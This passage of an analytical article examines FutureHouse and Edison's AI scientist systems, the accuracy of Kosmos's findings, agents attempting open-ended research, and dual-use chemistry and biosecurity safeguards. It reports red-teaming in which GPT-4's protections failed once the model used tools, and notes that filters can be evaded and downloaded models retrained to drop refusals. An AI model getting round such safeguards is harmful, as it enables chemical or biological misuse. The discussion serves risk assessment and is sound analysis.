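- The preprint's authors traced Robin's interest in Y-27632 to a single paper, which they cite as Si, Zheng and Zhao (2023), in *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*. By their account, it linked the compound to better phagocytosis in human RPE cells that were poor at it.
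- Catral, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, called ROCK a potential target in AMD six months before Robin's preprint. They worked with the same cell line, but studied autophagy, in which cells digest their own waste.

That leaves a fairly narrow new idea, which is to use ripasudil in particular for the dry form because of its effect on phagocytosis. The team conceded to Tran that this was no "move 37", the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016.

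White answered that people can debate how obvious the idea was, but that it will help patients in the end. This assumes that the drug works, which is still an open question. He has a better defence in the preprint, where he and his colleagues point out that useful ideas about existing drugs often sit in the literature for years. Their examples include a cancer drug whose ability to protect hearing went unnoticed for about ten years after scientists understood how the drug worked. If Robin can find many such ideas cheaply, it could be valuable even if each one looks obvious afterwards, but one disease is too few to show that it can.

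### How accurate Kosmos is

Robin's study passed peer review at *Nature*. The main evidence on Kosmos is a November 2025 paper by Mitchener and colleagues, a group of Edison staff and academic collaborators. They took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts, who could not see the code or citations behind the statements, marked 79.4% of them as supported.

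| Type of statement | Supported | Likely count | What the expert had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | Repeat the analysis and see whether the central idea held |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | Look for support in published papers |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | Judge whether the conclusion followed from the stated context |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts are inferred from them. With about 19 synthesis statements, the margin of error is wide, roughly 36% to 77%. The paper's list of contributions names ten people who evaluated Kosmos's output. All ten are co-authors and one works for Edison, so the abstract's description of those who checked the statements as "independent scientists" should be treated with some caution.

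The synthesis score matters most because a discovery is usually a synthesis. For example, the finding that a gene becomes less active with age becomes a discovery when it explains why certain neurons die. One of the refuted statements shows how Kosmos can fail at this step. In cooled mice, 31.0% of a certain class of brain fat was polyunsaturated, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes to cope with the cold. The expert doubted that such a small difference meant anything, especially as untreated mice fell in between. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

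The synthesis test was also lenient, since the experts had to assume that the context was correct. Suppose a conclusion rests on two data results, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and has a 57.9% chance of following if both are. If the errors are independent, the chance that both results hold and the conclusion follows is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42%. Real errors won't be independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the overall figure of 79.4% is a poor guide to whether a Kosmos discovery is true.

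A typical report has three or four narratives with about 25 claims each. At the overall error rate, 15 to 20 of the report's claims would be wrong, with nothing to mark which ones.

### The seven findings

Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings, of which three reproduce known results and four are "novel contributions". They describe only the seventh as a discovery that human researchers had missed.

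| Finding | Status in the paper | Point to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling makes mouse brains recycle nucleotides | Reproduced | Same data as the original study |
| Humid air during heating spoils perovskite solar cells | Reproduced | Same data as the original study |
| Neurons' connection counts follow a log-normal distribution | Reproduced | The original preprint was online, but a rerun with older models agreed |
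| The protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | New support for a known link | The proposed mechanism failed a check |
| A gene variant may protect against diabetes through the gene *SSR1* | New support for a known link | One of the checks was circular |
| Proteins around neurons decline late in Alzheimer's disease | New method | People chose and rewrote the summaries |
| Ageing neurons lose enzymes that hide an "eat-me" signal | New discovery | Evidence from gene activity only |

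The solar-cell run is a good example of a reproduction. Kosmos received measurements of temperature, humidity and solvent vapour from the manufacture of perovskite cells, and had to work out which conditions affected efficiency. Like the original researchers, it identified humidity during the heating step as a factor, with cells failing above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. It also found that the cells' current fell steadily as solvent vapour increased. The researchers had not reported this, but later confirmed it.

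This is impressive data analysis, but Kosmos had some help. Its instructions included a warning that it had "previously miscalculated fill factors", a measure of solar-cell quality, and specified which values to trust instead, so this was not a first attempt. Early runs for three of the other findings also gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. Mitchener and colleagues do not state how many runs they made to get the seven successes.

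For the new discovery, Kosmos had data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. Its task was to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage often begins, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. Kosmos found that *Atp10a*, the gene for one of a family of enzymes called flippases, became less active with age in the vulnerable neurons. It then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined as well. Flippases keep a fatty molecule, phosphatidylserine, on the inner side of the cell membrane. On the outside, this molecule prompts the brain's immune cells to engulf the cell. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons expose phosphatidylserine and that immune cells then remove the neurons. It also found that the relevant genes in those immune cells had become more active.

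The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in another group's mouse data, and a similar one appeared in human tissue from early Alzheimer's disease, so the decline in flippase genes is fairly credible. The explanation is less secure, because Mitchener and colleagues don't report measuring exposed phosphatidylserine or seeing immune cells engulf the neurons. They did much of the checking by having Edison's own data-analysis agent test the claim several times. This can catch an unstable calculation, but not a mistake that the agent makes consistently.

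The heart finding shows the gap between analysis and interpretation most clearly. Kosmos and a human analyst each identified 32 proteins that might affect scarring, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant changes SOD2 levels by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but the variant did not overlap any such site predicted in current databases. Laboratory tests of the SOD2 hypotheses were under way when the paper came out.

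In the diabetes study, the prompt asked Kosmos to rank genetic variants by agreement between datasets, experimental support and the probability that a variant was causal. These were the components of the score that Mitchener and colleagues write Kosmos devised without explicit instruction. They also report that the highest-scoring variants were 3.3 times as likely as the lowest-scoring ones to have support from ChIP-seq, an experiment that shows where proteins bind to DNA. Some of that difference was guaranteed, because the score includes a point for ChIP-seq support.

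### "Six months in a day"

The claim that Kosmos does six months of research in a day is based on two estimates. The first adds up the time a person would need for the tasks in an average run. Two hours for each of the 166 data analyses and 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers come to 332 + 375 = 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month.

The estimate of how long a person would take to do Kosmos's work assumes that they would need to do everything Kosmos did. A good scientist would reject most of the 1,500 papers after reading the title or abstract, and skip many of the analyses. The estimate counts two hours for every analysis, including those that produced nothing useful.

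The second estimate comes from seven collaborating research groups, who thought it would take 6.14 months on average to reach the findings of a 20-cycle run, with a standard deviation of 2.49. They estimated the calendar time a laboratory would need if it received the data on 1 January and used no AI tools. The survey had a separate question about the number of full-time staff. Calendar time could include weeks spent waiting or working on other projects, so six months is not the same as six months of labour. The groups were also judging findings they had already seen, and a laboratory working without AI is an increasingly unrealistic comparison.

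Neither estimate subtracts the time people spend cleaning and labeling the data before a run and finding out which claims are true afterward. If about half of 75 to 100 claims come from data analysis, and each of those takes the same two hours to check, checking just those would take two to three weeks.

Even a perfect estimate of the labour saved would not measure how much was learned. A wrong conclusion can take as many hours to produce as a right one, and 4.1 months of analysis might yield one important result or none. The groups did report more valuable findings from longer runs. That is better evidence of progress than hours worked, but it still relies on the groups' own opinion of the findings. For a drug company, a more useful measure would be the cost of each Kosmos hypothesis that passes a laboratory test, including the cost of testing those that fail.

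## What Rodriques and White say about automated science and dual-use risk

Both founders expect AI to take over much of the reasoning in biology while experiments stay slow. Rodriques's argument about misuse also depends on experiments lagging behind reasoning. If AI let experiments catch up, science would speed up and his argument would get weaker.

### Why language, and why not robots

Rodriques traces FutureHouse to an impression he formed during his doctorate at MIT. Even if neuroscientists had all the information needed to explain the brain, nobody would know, because nobody has time to read all the papers. "Natural language is the real language of science," he told MIT in mid-2025. He considers the models other groups train on DNA or proteins powerful, but thinks people can only state and reason about a discovery in words.

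Rodriques (2025) had already made the case that January in a Timmerman Report essay, *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology*. He complained that few actual biologists attend the meetings where people present such models. His example is a finding that involves how fats affect monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Neither a protein model nor a DNA model can represent it. A model of gene activity and the genome's shape might capture part of it but would still miss the fats. He worried that every discovery may need its own kind of model, unless someone simulates a whole organism atom by atom. Language avoids this problem because people can use it to describe any concept they can think of.

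This is persuasive about how scientists express a hypothesis, but less so about how they test it. A scientist can write that a fat changes a cell's behaviour without predicting by how much, and Kosmos worked only once it could analyse data as well as read. Rodriques seems to accept this. In *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, he distinguished models of the natural world from models of the process of doing science. FutureHouse builds the second kind, but he called models that design new proteins and antibodies the most exciting development in the field.

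Rodriques's view that thinking is easier to automate than lab work is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement. He told Duoto in March 2025 that animals have been evolving senses and movement for about 500 million years, and human-style cognition for only a few million. A biologist can tilt a tube to the light and see what is in it, but a robot with a camera struggles to do this. In Rodriques's laboratory, a broken gasket once leached a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results. A robot that can't sense well would be unlikely to notice a fault like that.

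Rodriques is nevertheless interested in humanoid robots. He compares research to building cars. A factory that makes 100,000 identical cars needs specialised machines, while someone building a single car needs a workshop. Researchers do most discovery experiments only once, so he wants general-purpose robots that can work as a graduate student does. His reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a humanoid robot has the same trouble seeing into the tube. In December 2025 he said that lab robots would be transformative but that the technology was "not at all there yet".

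White has been more doubtful. In a late 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, he called himself "pretty bearish on laboratory robotics" because so many companies had failed at it. FutureHouse used standard equipment such as robot arms and liquid handlers, but had decided not to make lab automation part of its mission. By January 2026 he thought an AI scientist might not need an automated laboratory. It could email a contract laboratory, or tell a person what to do and watch a video of the experiment. He told Latent Space that the bottleneck was "something silly", such as knowing which reagents were in stock and how long the others would take to arrive.

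### Running every reasonable analysis

Rodriques also thinks agents can expose selective analysis. If a dataset contains no real effect, a researcher who tries 20 independent tests has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, and may report only that result. In March 2025, Rodriques proposed that an agent run 100 analyses and show the whole distribution of p-values, accounting for how much the tests overlap. Statisticians already use a similar method called multiverse analysis, which would take much less work with agents.

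White described a similar method in January 2026. The agent repeats an analysis 100 times, and the researcher checks whether the conclusion depends on choices that reasonable people make differently. Such choices are common. White said human experts agree only about 70% of the time on BixBench, the founders' data-analysis benchmark.

The difficulty is deciding which analyses are reasonable, because 99 careless ones can outweigh one that handles the data properly. The method also wouldn't catch invented data, which Rodriques said would be as hard for a model to detect as for a person. A dishonest researcher could use the same agent to find a flattering result in minutes. The proposal would therefore help most if journals or readers ran the analyses themselves, on raw data that the researcher had to release.

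### The ten-year forecast

In 2023 the founders gave themselves ten years to build "semi-autonomous" AIs for research. In November 2025, Rodriques and White wrote that almost everything they had tried had "just worked", and that their original vision felt within reach. Two months later, White said that Rodriques regretted putting the ten-year figure in the launch announcement. White thinks he himself tends to expect too much progress over months and too little over years.

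A 12-hour Kosmos run is a fair example of semi-autonomous research, so by that modest standard they were about eight years too cautious. But in late 2024 White also doubted that, even in ten years, anyone could tell a system to explore the genes of the world's microbes and come back a year later to find the interesting ones explained. He expected people to set narrow goals and work with the system throughout. The November 2025 statement doesn't show that he was wrong about this harder task.

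White argued in 2024 that progress in biology depends on measurement, so even a very intelligent model could not cure cancer by reasoning alone. Rodriques agreed in December 2025 that some questions would need new experiments "even with infinite intelligence". Asked about predictions that AI will cure all diseases within ten years, he replied that "a decade is crazy", though he found 30 years plausible. Even if a drug stopped ageing in adults, it would take five to ten years to show that it worked. Companies must also manufacture each drug to a high standard and find enough patients, and both would be slow even without regulation.

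White estimated that it takes about seven years to go from identifying a disease mechanism to finishing phase 2 trials, which show whether a drug works. Suppose, for illustration, that reading and analysis take one of those years. An AI that did this work instantly would shorten the process to six years, making it only about 1.17 times as fast.

Rodriques reasonably answers that AI can improve the choice of trials even if it cannot shorten them. Each trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he thinks it absurd to suppose that companies now plan them using everything already known. If trials succeeded twice as often, companies would need half as many for each new drug. He also said he could be wrong about the decade, because doctors might come to trust biomarkers, measurements that predict whether a drug works, in place of full trials. His tone has stayed optimistic. After *Nature*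 published the Robin study in May 2026, Blekhman quoted him in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* as saying that AI would "massively accelerate the pace of science".

### A test without slow experiments

Machine-learning research is a useful comparison because its experiments run on computers and finish quickly. If slow laboratory work were the only obstacle, agents should do well there. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on each question, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

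The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas close to the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent half of its model budget. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

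Rodriques said in March 2025 that the cognitive work had turned out to be surprisingly easy for AI models, and that they were exceptionally good at generating hypotheses and drawing conclusions. The results from Kirgis and colleagues give some support to the claim about hypotheses but count heavily against the claim about conclusions. The agents also failed to recognise when an approach was not working, and recognising this is a large part of thinking like a scientist.

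The study covered only two papers, though. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The study did not include Kosmos, whose world model is meant to keep long projects on track. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

In January 2026 White named "scientific taste", the sense of which results are interesting, as the frontier for AI scientists. He and Rodriques had tried to teach it by asking people to choose between hypotheses. People responded to tone, detail and whether an experiment looked feasible, but paid little attention to how much the world would change if the hypothesis were true. Specialists who ranked Robin's hypotheses agreed on roughly the ten best, but beyond that their rankings were mostly noise, and their favorite was not the one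 that succeeded. White concluded that it was better to try many ideas and test them with data or experiments than to rely on opinion. That works for drug screening, where each test gives a clear result, but it helps less with an open question, where the researcher must first work out what would count as an answer.

White does not expect AI to put scientists out of work, because he sees no limit to the number of discoveries left to make. He imagines scientists supervising a hundred lines of research at once. But he conceded that a drug company with a million dollars might spend it on computing instead of ten new employees.

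### White's red-teaming and the ChemCrow safeguards

White began testing GPT-4 for OpenAI in August 2022, after the company noticed an article he had co-written on language models in chemistry. He was alarmed when the model gave convincing answers about dangerous chemicals, but relaxed after tracing the atoms from one step to the next and finding that it had made the chemistry up. By December he had connected it to chemistry tools and was worried again. He said OpenAI's early protections "had no influence whatsoever" once the model was using tools.

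Among ChemCrow's safeguards are two tools that Bran and colleagues included, one that checks a molecule against lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients and another that checks whether it is explosive. If a requested compound is on a control list, ChemCrow is supposed to stop. The paper still drew attention in Washington. White visited the White House, and according to Latent Space, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the work to the president.

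White later tested OpenAI's o1 and found in 2024 that it nearly completed some ambitious chemistry tasks but failed at key steps. He expected the next generation of models to get past those steps. OpenAI had also tested o1 on the protocol questions in FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, and White said it did better than people on them.

### Censoring chemical data

Lists of banned compounds don't help with chemicals that aren't on them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a model built for drug discovery could also propose new toxic molecules. In *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (2023), Campbell, Herington and White looked for a way to share chemical data without making such models easy to build.

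They describe misuse as a chain of barriers. Someone who wants to cause harm must choose a method, then design, make, test and deploy something, and each step takes skill or resources. In the simplest form of this model, the chance of success is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of passing one barrier, given that the person has passed the earlier ones. A safeguard can therefore help even if it affects only one step. The team aimed to stop individuals and small groups. They did not expect to stop a state, because it could produce its own data.

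Campbell and colleagues changed the data because people can get around safeguards applied to the model. Skilled users can evade filters on a model's answers, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can switch the filters off. Developers can also weaken the model itself, but someone can still modify it or train another.

Each record pairs a molecule *x* with a measured property *y*. The publisher marks a range of values as sensitive, for example everything above a threshold, and adds random noise only to records in that range. The aim is for a model f̂ trained on the data to have a much larger expected error inside the range than outside it:

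E[(f̂(x) − y)² | sensitive] ≫ E[(f̂(x) − y)² | not sensitive]

Expected error has two parts, bias (being wrong in a consistent direction) and variance (giving different answers when trained on different data). In theory, noise in the property *y* should add only variance, while noise in the molecule *x* should also add bias, because it blurs the relation between structure and property and flattens the predictions. Campbell and colleagues tested this on three kinds of model.

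| Model | Data | Effect of noise | Effect of leaving sensitive records out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve, fitted by least squares | Synthetic | As predicted: noise in *y* added variance, noise in *x* added both | Large error in the sensitive range, but more variance everywhere |
| Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | Synthetic, 50 inputs | Error rose mainly in the sensitive range | Less error there than with noise in *x* |
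| Graph convolutional network, which reads a molecule as linked atoms | Measured lipophilicity, the preference for an oily solvent over water | Noise in *x* worked; noise in *y* did little | Worked about as well as noise in *x* |

For the third model, the team could not add random numbers to a molecule, so they replaced the molecule with a similar one. They tried four thresholds. When most of the data fell in the sensitive range, noise in *y* only made the model worse.

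On the only real chemical data, deleting the sensitive records worked about as well as the new method. The advantage of noise is that the publisher can adjust the amount. That may be useful, but the case for it would be stronger if the team had tested toxicity, the property that matters here. They leave other prediction tasks, and how well the method would work in real use, to later research.

Even with better noise, the method would obscure the most toxic compounds, for which chemists most need accurate toxicity predictions to avoid making something dangerous by accident. The authors recognise this trade-off. The method can also protect only data that nobody has already published in clean form.

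Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins has proposed controlling access instead. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, she sets out "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would restrict the most dangerous biological data while still allowing research. Approved scientists could use accurate data, but someone would have to decide whom to approve.

### Rodriques on biosecurity

In March 2025 Rodriques said that some people concerned about biosecurity assume FutureHouse's work will be dangerous. He replied that in biology "you have to bring things into the world", so an idea on a screen harms nobody until someone makes it. But he then said that FutureHouse wants to manipulate human biology to cure disease, and that anyone who can do that can also create very dangerous things. "We think about it a lot," he said.

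Rodriques is relying on the making and testing steps to remain barriers while AI makes design easier. White gave this view some support in January 2026. He thought that much of what a malicious person would need was already public and that the hard part was mostly physical work, and he had seen little evidence of AI speeding it up in practice. But he also saw a "second wave" of scenarios that had seemed far-fetched two years earlier and now looked realistic, including AI helping to fix laboratory problems as they arise. He said his opinion was "not formed fully".

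Others think the evidence is already strong. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that AI is crossing critical thresholds in biology. One of his examples is a model that designed working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Thottunkal argues in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) that AI and synthetic biology are lowering practical barriers as well as intellectual ones. Pannu discusses models that can already troubleshoot laboratory work.

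AI helped design the viruses, but people still had to build and test them, so the result does not refute Rodriques's argument. AI help with troubleshooting is a stronger objection, because it makes building and testing easier, and his argument relies on that step. The best evidence would come from trials comparing how people do harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI.

The risk also depends heavily on who is using the AI. Moulange thinks the response so far has focused on the wrong threat actors. In the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things*, mattsbiodefense (2026) likewise places the biggest risks with people who have some biological experience, and calls coding agents a major concern. The physical barrier is highest for a beginner and much lower for a trained biologist with a laboratory, the kind of user Kosmos is for. If the founders get the lab robots and AI-guided experiments they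 hope for, the barrier will fall for everyone. Rodriques fairly explains why today's tools are less dangerous than they sound, but his argument is little reassurance about the system he wants to build.

Eric Schmidt, FutureHouse's main funder, has been blunter, telling the BBC in February 2025 that he worried about someone using AI to carry out a biological attack. The next month he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which they argue for keeping AI that could help build weapons away from terrorists. Hendrycks discussed the paper in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). Harvard's Belfer Center warns that weak rules could permit catastrophic misuse and that excessive ones could slow medical research.

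### What the two organisations have put in place

FutureHouse's clearest published safeguards are for ether0, its chemistry model. Anyone can download the model, as FutureHouse announced in *ether0* (June 2025), and the licence allows any use. Before release, the team trained it to refuse requests involving compounds on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and questions about making explosives or poisons.

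The developers acknowledge on ether0's information page that the model can alter a molecule's toxicity. In an edit there by whitead, apparently White's account, they say they did not consider this a significant risk because the structures of toxic compounds are generally known, and because ether0 gives no more help with practical skills such as purification than a web search or a language model of similar size.

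That is plausible for a small, specialised model. But an objection that White and his co-authors made in 2023 applies to the refusals. Someone with moderate skill can retrain a downloaded model, and FutureHouse can't withdraw the copies. The protection therefore comes mainly from the information ether0 lacks, which would be less reassuring in a more capable successor.

Kosmos is easier to control because Edison can refuse a request or close an account, at least where it hosts the system itself. Kosmos runs code on isolated computers to protect customers' data and passwords, not to prevent misuse. In July 2026 White and colleagues wrote that Edison wanted to learn how to make AI scientists "secure and safe for broad use". They presented this as a research goal and did not say who may use Kosmos for work on dangerous organisms, which requests it should refuse, or how Edison tests for misuse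 before releasing a new version.
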